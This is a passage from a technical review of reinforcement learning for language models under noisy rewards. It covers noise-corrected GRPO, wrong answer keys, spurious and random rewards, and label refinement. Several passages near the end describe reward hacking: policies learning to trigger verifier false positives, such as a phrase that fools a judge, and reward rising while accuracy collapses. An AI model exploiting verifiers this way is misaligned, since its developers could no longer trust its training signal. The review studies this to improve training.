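CleanRM uses the same formula with separate error rates for each example. With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, the denominator is 0.7, so a recorded reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a recorded reward of 0 becomes -0.14. Averaged over the errors, right responses again get 1 and wrong ones get 0. The advantage is each corrected reward minus the group's mean, as in Dr. GRPO.

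This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO. It shifts all rewards by one constant and multiplies them by another. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the shift, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the multiplier because the standard deviation has grown by the same factor.

El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be with clean rewards. If a share $p$ of responses is right, clean rewards have a variance of $p(1-p)$. Flips add to this, by an amount that depends only on $p$ and the two error rates. The method computes the variance of the corrected rewards in the group and subtracts the part due to flips:

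$$Z = \widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat r) - \frac{\bar r f_-(1-f_-) + (1-\bar r) f_+(1-f_+)}{(1-f_+-f_-)^2},$$

where $\bar r$, the group's mean corrected reward, stands in for $p$. At the rates above, with half the responses right, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.505, of which flips account for 0.255. That leaves 0.25, the variance of clean rewards, so the method divides by $\sqrt{Z} = 0.5$.

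This works on average over many responses, but the experiments used only five per prompt. The table shows how much larger the advantages become when GRPO divides by $\sqrt{Z}$ instead of the ordinary standard deviation. The last column uses the rates the team measured for AceMath-7B-RM, one of their reward models.

| Responses accepted, out of five | $f_+ = 0.1$, $f_- = 0.2$ | $f_+ = 0.02$, $f_- = 0.39$ |
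|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.16 |
| 4 | 2.24 | $Z$ is negative |

Even with a perfect policy, a verifier that rejects 39% of right answers accepts only about three out of five on average, so four acceptances in a group of five give an estimated success rate above 100% and a negative $Z$. The method then replaces $Z$ with a small positive number, and dividing by its square root makes the advantages in that group very large. If a policy is right 75% of the time, about one group in eight would have four acceptances.

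### Measured gains

The team trained two small models with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on APPS, a set of programming problems. All figures are accuracy on test problems, measured against the true answers.

| Task and reward model | $f_+$ | $f_-$ | Policy | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
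| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| GSM8K, AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K, AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| APPS, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.233 | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.01% | 10.50% |
| APPS, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.233 | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.55% | 8.68% |

The gains on GSM8K range from 2.3 to 6.7 points. The gains on APPS are smaller, at 1.5 and 0.13 points, even though the reward model there accepts more than half of the wrong programs and so leaves the most room for correction.

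In a second set of experiments, the team started from true rewards and flipped them at known rates. They used GSM8K for the two smallest models and MATH, a harder set of competition problems, for models of up to 4 billion parameters.

| Policy | Clean rewards | Rates 0.1 and 0.2: uncorrected | Corrected | Rates 0.3 and 0.4: uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
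| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.9% | 39.7% | 43.3% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.8% | 51.0% | 51.7% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2% | 39.5% | 45.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

The correction helped in all 22 full-length comparisons that used Dr. GRPO, including some at further noise levels for the two smallest models. But it usually recovered only part of the lost accuracy. With Qwen3-4B, it recovered 44% of the loss at the lower noise rates and 25% at the higher ones.

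Full recovery would be surprising, because a correction can't restore the information lost when rewards are flipped. For a policy that is right half the time, about two noisy rewards provide as much information as one clean reward when the two flip rates are 0.1 and 0.2. At rates of 0.3 and 0.4, it takes about eleven.

### The constant-scaling objection

For Dr. GRPO, the correction reduces to something very simple. Subtracting the group's mean cancels $f_+$ in the numerator, so the advantage of response $i$ is

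$$\hat A_i = \frac{\tilde r_i - \operatorname{mean}(\tilde r)}{1-f_+-f_-}.$$

El Mansouri and colleagues use the same pair of rates for all prompts, so the denominator never changes. At rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the method only multiplies every advantage by 1.43. Training therefore still reinforces responses that the reward model wrongly accepts, and does so 43% more strongly.

A developer could do the same without knowing any error rates. In plain gradient descent, multiplying the advantages by 1.43 is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1.43 and dividing the weight of the KL penalty by 1.43. To show that the estimated rates matter, an experiment would have to compare the correction with uncorrected training after retuning the learning rate and KL weight. The appendices contain no such comparison and list one learning rate ($10^{-6}$), one KL weight (0.01) and one random seed.

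Theory also suggests that uncorrected training already moves in the right direction. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed GRPO with constant error rates. The average advantage of right responses exceeds that of wrong ones by

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad J = 1-f_+-f_-,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. As long as $J$ is positive, their model predicts that noise slows learning without changing where it ends. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports evidence against that prediction. In these experiments, Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters trained on GSM8K with injected errors, and sampling many more responses per prompt did not close the accuracy gap. If noise does cost more than speed, though, a larger multiplier is an unlikely cure, since it adds no information.

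The choice of optimizer makes the reported gains harder to explain. The team used AdamW, which divides each gradient by its recent size, so a constant multiplier mostly cancels. The correction then mainly weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward, as if the penalty's weight had dropped from 0.01 to 0.007. According to the team's theory, noise lowers final accuracy through this penalty. Their derivation, applied to Dr. GRPO, implies that training multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{J/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the KL weight. With $\beta = 0.01$, that is $e^{100}$ for clean rewards and $e^{70}$ for noisy ones. Either factor makes a right answer nearly certain, so the theory predicts no visible difference in final accuracy at these settings.

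The measured differences are large, up to 15.5 points for Llama-3.2-1B at rates of 0.2 and 0.3. Chance alone is unlikely to explain improvements in all 22 full-length comparisons, even though many of the runs share a model and a seed. The correction probably helps in this setup, but the experiments don't show that it does so by removing bias.

Three other results support the same conclusion. In one, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with corrected training on noisy rewards, compared with 65.7% with training on clean rewards. An unbiased correction should at best match clean training. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, which reduces overfitting. The training settings may instead have been poorly suited to this model, in which case multiplying the advantages by 1.43 would have helped with clean rewards too, but they did not test this.

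The team also tried ordinary GRPO with corrected rewards but without $Z$. By their own algebra, this is identical to uncorrected GRPO. With Qwen3-0.6B, it scored 72.8% compared with 76.5% for uncorrected GRPO under one reward model, and 73.1% compared with 72.4% under the other. They took the drop under the first reward model as confirmation that the variance estimate is necessary. But two identical methods can differ by 3.7 points only if results vary that much between runs or the code does something the paper doesn't describe. The full correction with $Z$ gained 2.7 and 2.8 points over uncorrected GRPO, which is less than this unexplained gap.

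The main experiments omitted ratio clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how much one batch of responses can change the policy. The team restored it in 50-step runs with Llama-3.2-1B.

| Error rates | No clipping, uncorrected | No clipping, corrected | Standard clipping, uncorrected | Standard clipping, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 51.3% | 58.0% | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 47.0% | 52.8% | 53.8% | 58.8% |
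| 0.3 and 0.4 | 41.8% | 47.4% | 48.5% | 56.2% |

Clipping alone did about as well as the correction alone, and using both worked best. With a tighter clipping range, however, the correction's gain shrank to about one point at the two lower noise levels and became a loss of 1.2 points at the highest. Because the correction's benefit depends so much on the permitted size of an update, it may come from the size of the updates the correction produces.

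### Where the error rates come from

The measured error rates may differ from those in training. The false positive rate was measured on correct answers that had been corrupted by changing numbers or adding bugs. A policy can instead misread a problem and write a consistent, persuasive solution, which a reward model that detects altered numbers may still accept. The false negative rate was measured on the dataset's reference answers, whose style may differ from the policy's.

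The results offer some support for this concern. Policies trained on uncorrected rewards from AceMath-7B-RM did worse in every comparison than those trained on uncorrected rewards from Llama3.1-8B-ORM, by 11.5 points for Llama-3.2-1B. The measured rates would lead one to expect the opposite, because AceMath-7B-RM has the higher $J$ (0.59, compared with 0.46) and rarely produces false positives, which Gupta and Joshi report do more harm than false negatives at equal $J$.

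The sample may also have been smaller than the paper implies. Setting aside 20% of GSM8K gives 747 intact and 747 spoiled answers, but dividing a whole number of errors by 747 can't give the published rates of 0.2157 and 0.3235, even after rounding. Those rates match 22 and 33 errors out of 102.

With Dr. GRPO, a wrong estimate of the reward model's error rates does little harm because it only changes the multiplier. If AceMath-7B-RM really accepted 20% of the policy's wrong answers, the multiplier should have been 2.45 instead of 1.70, but AdamW would mostly cancel the difference. Because of this cancellation, even an accurate estimate adds little.

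The correction would matter more if it used separate rates for different kinds of prompts. If $J$ were 0.9 for arithmetic and 0.3 for geometry, the method would multiply advantages by 1.1 and 3.3, so the model would no longer learn geometry more slowly just because the geometry verifier is worse. If $J$ were negative for some prompts, the correction would reverse their advantages, which a higher learning rate cannot do. El Mansouri and colleagues leave such rates to future work.

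### Backward and forward correction

Some months earlier, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Their backward correction turns the recorded reward into an unbiased one. It requires both error rates and becomes very noisy as their sum approaches 1.

Their forward correction requires only the false negative rate. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average update, so only the difference between the average rewards for right and wrong responses matters. One way to apply the correction is to give accepted responses a weight of $f_-$ and rejected responses a weight of $-(1-f_-)$. With $f_- = 0.2$, these weights are 0.2 and -0.8. Right responses then average $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$, whatever the false positive rate. Wrong responses average -0.7 if the verifier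 accepts 10% of them. Training therefore pushes the policy away from wrong responses 70% as strongly as it would with clean rewards, and the correction never requires dividing by a small number.

The constant-scaling objection also applies here. These weights are the recorded reward minus 0.8, and when the rates are constant, the recorded reward already gives the right average direction. Any benefit has to come from smaller random fluctuations or from how the correction interacts with group normalization. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues apply both their corrections after that normalization, which would otherwise cancel them.

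Cai and colleagues have a better way to estimate the error rate. During training, a small language model rechecks about 10% of the responses that a rule-based checker rejects. Suppose the checker accepts 60 of 100 responses and rejects 40. If the small model rechecks four of the rejected responses and finds that one is correct, then about ten of the 40 were correct. Assuming all 60 accepted responses are correct, the false negative rate is 10 out of 70, or about 14%. This estimate is based on the policy's own responses and is updated as they change.

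Gupta and Joshi report that forward correction scored 31.2 and uncorrected training 20.4 when artificial false negatives depended on the format of the answer. With real verifiers, forward correction gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found no significant benefit when the answer keys themselves were wrong.

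If a second verifier is available, it may be simpler to use its verdicts directly. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, in which a model of 1.5 billion parameters rechecks every response that the rule-based checker rejects. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. That gain is at the top of the range for forward correction, although the studies aren't directly comparable. Rechecking also repairs individual rewards instead of adjusting for an average error rate. However, the second verifier may introduce its own false positives, and TinyV's false positive rate is unreported.

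Neither noise-corrected GRPO nor Cai and colleagues' methods have been tested on false positives that a policy can learn to trigger, such as a phrase that reliably fools a judge. The error rate rises as the policy learns to use the phrase, and a larger multiplier would make it learn faster.

### Filtering and discounting unreliable scores

The continuous scores from a learned reward model may be more reliable at some levels than at others. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) therefore leave some responses out of the PPO update. If middling scores are poor indicators of quality, for example, a filter can keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. To choose among filters, the team compared reward-model scores with actual performance on the responses each filter kept, and looked for a high $R^2$ between the two.

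Filtering improved the results of 7-billion-parameter models by 7.9% on HumanEval and 0.7% on MBPP, two standard sets of programming tasks, and by 10.0% on a harder set the team built from LeetCode contests. It also helped on two sets of math problems. The constant-scaling objection doesn't apply, because filtering changes which responses count.

However, a high $R^2$ doesn't prove that a filter has removed unreliable scores. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error that varies as much as true quality does, so scores are equally reliable at every level. Over all responses, $R^2$ is 0.50. Keeping only the top and bottom quarters raises it to 0.65 because the remaining responses differ more from each other. Such a filter could still help training because clear contrasts make each response more useful, even though the reward model is no worse in the middle. The criterion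 also requires true scores for a sample of responses. Unit tests can provide these for code, but developers usually lack true scores for open-ended requests, where they depend most on reward models.

Contrastive rewards target a different error. A reward model may score all responses to one prompt too high, perhaps because of the topic. A contrastive reward subtracts the score of one or more baseline responses to the same prompt, which cancels any error they share. GRPO already does this by subtracting the group's mean. The subtraction does not correct errors that favor one response over another, such as a bias toward longer responses. El Mansouri and colleagues also point out that contrastive methods lack a formal model of the noise, so they do not estimate how much error remains.

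Ensembles treat disagreement between reward models as a sign that a reward may be unreliable. Suppose that three models score one response 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, and another 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9. The averages are 2.5 and 2.0. If the reward is the average minus one standard deviation, the first response gets 1.3 and the second gets 1.9, so the response on which the models agree earns the higher reward. This discourages a policy from exploiting one model's quirk, but it also penalizes good answers that are unusual enough for the models to disagree about them.

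Mistakes that the judges share go undetected, as with the committees used to clean data. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language models used as judges were worth only about two independent votes. In the same study, better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. The methods for combining judges that Gupta and Joshi review have not been tried in reinforcement learning.

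### Replacing wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key causes a more serious error, because even a perfect verifier then rejects every right response to that problem. Rescaling can't help, but the policy's own answers may reveal the mistake. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use those answers to replace suspect keys during training. They call this method Online Label Refinement (OLR).

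Yang and colleagues distinguish between inactive and active wrong answer keys, a distinction that has no counterpart in ordinary classification. A key is inactive if the policy never produces its wrong answer, so every response gets a reward of 0 and the problem is wasted. If the policy sometimes gives the wrong answer in the key, the key is active and training reinforces that answer.

Early in training, the policy's most common answer became correct more often, whether the problem's answer key was right or wrong. The team attributes this to shared parameters, since learning to solve one problem also helps with similar ones. Later, accuracy on problems with wrong keys fell behind accuracy on those with right keys.

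OLR uses the early phase. For every problem, it records the most common answer in each pass through the data and the share of responses that gave it. After a warm-up, it replaces the key with the current most common answer if that share has been rising and the same answer has been the most common most often in past passes. Otherwise, it keeps the original key. Suppose the key is 12, but 15 is the most common answer in three successive passes, given by three, four and then five of eight responses. The share rises by 0.125 per pass and 15 stays the most common answer, so it becomes the new key.

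The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 math problems and made between 10 and 90% of the keys wrong. On average, OLR raised accuracy on six math benchmarks by 3.6 points with inactive keys and 3.9 points with active ones. On three benchmarks from other domains, the gains were 3.3 and 4.6 points. The benefit depended strongly on how many keys were wrong. These are the math averages with inactive keys:

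| Wrong keys | GRPO | GRPO with OLR |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% |

OLR did as well with half the answer keys wrong as with a tenth wrong. If the overall average of 3.6 points weights the five noise levels equally, the gains at 70% and 90% noise must have averaged only about 1.5 points. Smaller gains at these levels make sense, because the policy needs to learn from enough correctly keyed problems before it can apply what it learned to the rest.

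The proof behind OLR assumes that the policy starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one in the key. This assumption can fail on hard problems, and a policy that grows steadily more confident in a common mistake meets both of OLR's conditions. A correct key offers some protection because it penalizes the mistake, which should stop the mistake from becoming more common. An active wrong key instead rewards its own answer and makes that answer more common.

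Results from training on majority answers alone are a further reason for caution. Gupta and Joshi report that this method can work very well on small problem sets, raising one 7-billion-parameter model's score from 12.9 to 40.2 on the AIME 2024 competition problems. In one study that used a full training corpus, every self-generated reward eventually led to collapse. In one of those runs, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. OLR should be safer because it keeps the original key whenever its conditions fail, but its main tests used only 800 problems and its largest training set had 4,000.

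### Pooling several human replies

In some tasks the noise comes from choosing one person's answer as the standard when several are valid. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that recommend films and other titles, using Reddit requests that drew several replies. The leading method, Rank-GRPO, makes each reply a separate training example and rewards a generated list for containing the titles in that reply.

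Suppose five people each suggest two titles. List X contains both of Ana's suggestions and one of Ben's. List Y contains one title each from Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev. Y matches four suggestions and X only three, but X scores higher if the training example is Ana's reply, and the two tie if it is Ben's. Li and colleagues calculated that 85% of the variance in Rank-GRPO's advantages came from which reply was drawn. In more than half of the comparisons, every list got the same score, so the policy learned nothing from them.

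The ReMaRk method gives a list credit for every title that anyone suggested and samples each request equally often instead of once per reply. It uses a statistical principle called Rao–Blackwellization. Averaging a reward over an irrelevant random choice removes the variance that the choice introduced and, as long as the advantages keep their scale, leaves the expected update unchanged. Rescaling the advantages could not achieve this because it would magnify the variance too.

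ReMaRk matched Rank-GRPO's 2,000-step results in 25 to 53% as many training steps. The tests covered three datasets and seven models, the largest with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. After 2,000 steps, ReMaRk led by 0.8 to 1.6 points in recall, the share of people's suggestions that appear among the model's top 20. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* reports that ReMaRk reached 23.56% recall with Llama-3.2-3B after 2,000 steps, close to the 23.65% of a published Rank-GRPO model trained for 15,800 steps. In another test, the team kept Rank-GRPO's reward and only averaged its update over all replies. That change alone gained 0.93 points over three random seeds, so much of the benefit comes from removing the random draw.

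ReMaRk's advantage over Rank-GRPO is mostly speed. When the team trained both methods until neither improved further, ReMaRk was never significantly worse, and in four of seven pairs it reached Rank-GRPO's best result with 18 to 63% of the computing time. The idea also worked on ProtoQA, a set of questions each answered by about 100 people, raising recall among the top ten answers by 3.67 points.

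Pooling requires several replies to the same request. When a request has only one, ReMaRk gives the same reward as Rank-GRPO. Many preference datasets have a single label per comparison, so there is nothing to pool. Pooling also suits tasks where different people's answers can all be right, such as recommending films, because one list can include both Ana's and Ben's favorites. It is less suited to tasks where people want incompatible things from a single reply, such as brevity and detail.

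## Whether training tolerates wrong rewards without correction

Correcting rewards is worthwhile only if uncorrected errors substantially harm training, and several experiments suggest that they often don't. In the best known of these, a language model learned mathematics almost as well with 40% of its rewards reversed as with accurate ones. Later work found that a different kind of error greatly reduced performance, and much of the disagreement comes from how each team defined noise.

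### Reversing 40% of the rewards

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 math problems. They reversed the rewards for each problem with a fixed probability, so that right answers got 0 and wrong answers got 1 across all four of the model's responses. They also tried a reward that ignores the answer and gives 0.025 for each of 40 phrases such as "we know that", minus a penalty for repetition. The table shows the best accuracy on MATH-500 during training.

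| Reward | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Before training | 4.8% |
| Accurate rewards | 75.9% |
| Rewards reversed on 40% of problems | 72.0% |
| Phrases only | 70.2% |

At 50%, where the reward carries no information about correctness, training failed.

Much of the 67-point gain probably isn't better mathematics, so comparing the 4-point loss with it may understate the effect of wrong rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, measured 41.6% for the same model before any training, using a different prompt, so more than half of the improvement could come from learning to respond properly to Lv and colleagues' prompt. The phrase reward is a more useful baseline. Checking answers scored 5.6 points higher than the phrase reward, and reversing 40% of the rewards removed 3.8 of those points. That is about two-thirds, but the proportion is rough because these are peak scores from fluctuating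 runs. Checking answers also kept training stable, whereas the phrase reward eventually produced reasoning so long that the model ran out of space before answering.

Llama-3.1-8B was far less tolerant, and its accuracy fell to 0 when 30% of problems had reversed rewards. Lv and colleagues consider such a weak reasoner of limited interest. Still, the constant-error theory predicts only slower learning at that error rate, so the error rate alone doesn't determine the outcome.

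*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similar tolerance on programming tasks, where unit tests provide the reward. The table shows a model's highest average test score at some of the study's error rates.

| False negative rate | False positive rate 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 0.30 | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 0.50 | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

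In the bottom right cell, the reward is random, yet the model reached 0.781. Most of the score in every cell must therefore come from something other than accurate rewards, such as the model's existing ability. That leaves a range of only about 0.11 in which noise could show an effect. Each figure is also the best of about 26 evaluations with one random seed, which favors runs that fluctuate. According to Gupta and Joshi, the same study found that flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by less than 2. Lv and colleagues had expected errors on individual responses to be less harmful.

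Some natural errors are harmless too. Gupta and Joshi cite a preregistered experiment whose unit tests accepted some wrong programs. This inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2 points. However, a test on the training task can miss damage on other tasks. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, training on uncorrected noisy rewards for mathematics lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9.

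### Noise in reward models

Learned reward models can tolerate a good deal of random labeling error. Uniform flips act mainly like a reduction in dataset size. At a flip rate of 20%, it takes about 2.8 noisy labels to match one clean label, so if each doubling of the data adds 2 points of accuracy, the flips lower accuracy by about 3 points.

Concentrated errors do more harm than scattered ones. When Xu and colleagues flipped preference labels based on features, the ranking accuracy of their smallest DPO policy fell close to chance.

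The policy must then learn from the reward model's imperfect scores. Lv and colleagues trained reward models to 85%, 75% and 65% accuracy on HelpSteer3, a dataset of open-ended requests with human ratings, and used each to train Qwen-2.5-7B. GPT-4o then compared the policies on 200 prompts. The policy trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by 4 points and the one trained with the 65% model by 25 points, counting wins minus losses.

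The first result is weak evidence of tolerance, because with 200 prompts the margin of error is around 10 points. The second result may exaggerate the effect of errors, because the 65% model also scored most responses near 0.5, so its signal was weak even when it was right. Adding a bonus for reasoning phrases to low-scoring responses reduced the gap from 25 points to 8.

No single level of judge accuracy seems to be enough in every setting. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

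### Random and incorrect rewards

Shao and colleagues went further and removed the connection between reward and correctness. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, with five rewards.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
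| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so training must have brought out something the model could already do. One such ability was writing Python code as part of its reasoning, though it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained code, and it got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points.

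The gains were much smaller on new problems. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data cutoff, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed accuracy by between -0.4 and 4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models seldom benefited from random or incorrect rewards on any test. In a 2026 revision of the abstract, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models don't reflect real improvements in capability.

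Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a related objection to several reinforcement learning papers, including this one. They found that the scores these papers reported for untrained models differed from official or standardized results. They argue that training should at least beat what good prompting achieves without it.

### When the wrong answers are really wrong

Zhu and Kang checked the dataset behind the result for incorrect answers and found that many of the "wrong" answers were right. In a random sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form. Training on these answers came within 5 points of training on right ones, which had seemed to show that the answer key hardly matters.

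They then cleaned the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed all valid answers to each problem, and a rule-based checker and GPT-5 compared the supposedly wrong answer with that list. This removed 16.4% of the problems and left 12,769. The authors inspected a final sample of 100 by hand and found no errors.

On the cleaned dataset, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained only on wrong answers than when trained on correct ones. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME problems and 8.5 on AMC, another mathematics competition. Training on wrong answers did no better than rewarding any boxed answer, which suggests that it taught the model little beyond the format. Shao and colleagues had proposed that learning the format was one reason why incorrect answers might help. When given several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong answers scored up to 6.1 points lower than it had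 before training.

The average loss grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. Zhu and Kang found no level that was clearly safe.

The cleaning doesn't affect the coin-toss result, because a coin toss uses no answer key. In their own random condition, Zhu and Kang replaced each answer in the key with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain the large drop, because the only response in a group of 16 to match the random number would receive an advantage of 3.9.

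The team also tested whether better algorithms could make up for wrong answers. With half the answers wrong, they compared ordinary GRPO with five alternatives:

- Dr. GRPO
- TIS, which corrects for differences between the systems that generate and score tokens
- DAPO, which skips groups with identical rewards
- SAPO, which limits updates more smoothly
- PGFC, the forward correction from Cai and colleagues

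All five methods scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct answers, and none beat GRPO trained on the noisy data by more than 2 points on every benchmark. PGFC failed even though the team gave it the true error rate.

### Correcting 600 database questions

Human annotation errors gave similar results. BIRD is a dataset of questions that a model must translate into SQL, a database query language. Zhu and Kang randomly sampled 600 of its training questions. Pairs of authors checked and corrected them, finding errors in 372 (62%).

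They then trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on either the original or the corrected questions. Every model was more accurate when trained on the corrected questions, by 5.7 to 12.1 points. Models trained with PGFC on the original questions remained 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on the corrected ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, PGFC did significantly worse than plain GRPO on the same data.

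This experiment matters because the errors are real and the models are far larger than those in most noise studies. All five results are in the same direction, so the overall effect is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the effect for any one model is uncertain because a 498-question test set gives a standard error of up to about 3 points.

It is less clear whether the result would hold for a larger training set. Each model trained on the same few hundred questions ten times, so it had repeated chances to learn each wrong query. The runs also used LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. The file of corrected questions appears to contain 588 entries instead of 600. If the missing 12 were the hardest to fix, the corrected set had a slight advantage, though probably not enough to explain the gap.

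### Flipped rewards and wrong answer keys

Suppose a policy generates 16 responses to a problem whose answer is 40. Eight give 40, six give 36, and two give other wrong answers. The table shows each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward.

| Response | Correct key | Independent 40% flips, on average | Key says 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight saying 40 | 0.5 | 0.1 | -0.375 |
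| Six saying 36 | -0.5 | -0.1 | 0.625 |
| Two others | -0.5 | -0.1 | -0.375 |

With independent flips, right responses earn a reward 60% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time. The expected advantage shrinks to a fifth of its noise-free size but keeps its sign. In this example, wrong responses still earn more rewards than right ones by chance in about 14% of groups, and the two are equal in another 14%. Averaged over many groups, the advantages favor right responses. Multiplying the advantages by five, as noise-corrected GRPO would, restores their average size but also magnifies the random error.

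Each time the problem comes up in training, the wrong key pushes the policy away from 40 and toward 36. Multiplying by a positive number only makes that push stronger. Reversing it would require information that this particular key is wrong. PGFC had the overall error rate, half the keys, but no information about which keys were wrong.

This difference explains why rescaling can't repair wrong keys, but it doesn't fully explain why Lv and colleagues found training so tolerant of flipped rewards. Their flips were not independent across responses, because they reversed the rewards for all of a problem's responses together. Every right response to that problem was then rewarded as if it were wrong, much as with a wrong key. The 150 training steps they show covered at most about 19,000 of the 57,000 problems, so the model didn't return to a problem with a new random choice of whether to flip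 its rewards.

Training succeeded because the problems with correct rewards outnumbered those with reversed rewards. In a batch of 128 problems, about 77 would push the model toward right answers and 51 would push it away from them. This majority only helps if what the model learns from one problem carries over to others.

The same averaging can protect against wrong keys. If 40% of problems had a wrong key like the one above, right responses would still have an average advantage of $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.375 = 0.15$, compared with 0.1 with flips. At 50%, the advantage would be about 0.06 with wrong keys and zero with flips. Consistent with this, Lv and colleagues' training failed with 50% flips, but Zhu and Kang's models still learned with half the keys wrong. The 8 to 10 point losses come from training in which every key was wrong, so there were no correctly keyed problems to offset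 the errors.

Wrong answer keys do more harm when training repeats them. When Zhu and Kang trained a model on only wrong answers, accuracy peaked around step 200, near the end of the first pass through the data, and then declined over two more passes. The wrong answers also came from the model itself, so the keys probably reinforced misconceptions that affect many problems. The model received 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on the correct ones because it already tended to give those answers.

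*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that even repeated wrong answer keys don't always prevent learning. The researchers replaced between 0 and 90% of the keys with the wrong answer that the model gave most often. Most runs used 2,048 problems, so 300 steps at a batch size of 64 would visit each problem about nine times.

Most models did nearly as well with up to 30% of the answer keys wrong as they did with correct keys. Qwen models trained on mathematics and science kept their gains with up to 70% of the keys wrong. Llama models, and Qwen models trained on graph puzzles, did worse once half the keys were wrong.

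Part of the apparent conflict with Zhu and Kang comes from measuring the effect differently. A model that gains 25 points instead of 30 has kept most of its gain but is 5 points worse than it could have been. The effect of a wrong key also depends on how often the policy gives the same wrong answer. If only two of the 16 responses had given 36, the wrong key would have given right responses an advantage of -0.125 instead of -0.375. A model whose mistakes are scattered should therefore tolerate more wrong keys than one that keeps making the same mistake.

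### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Errors tied to a feature of the response can be worse than flipped rewards or wrong answer keys, because the policy can make them more frequent. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with deliberately faulty verifiers. The task was adding decimal numbers, so they could always compute the true answer.

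Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy, and the same was true of most errors in which the verifier rejected correct answers. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though more slowly.

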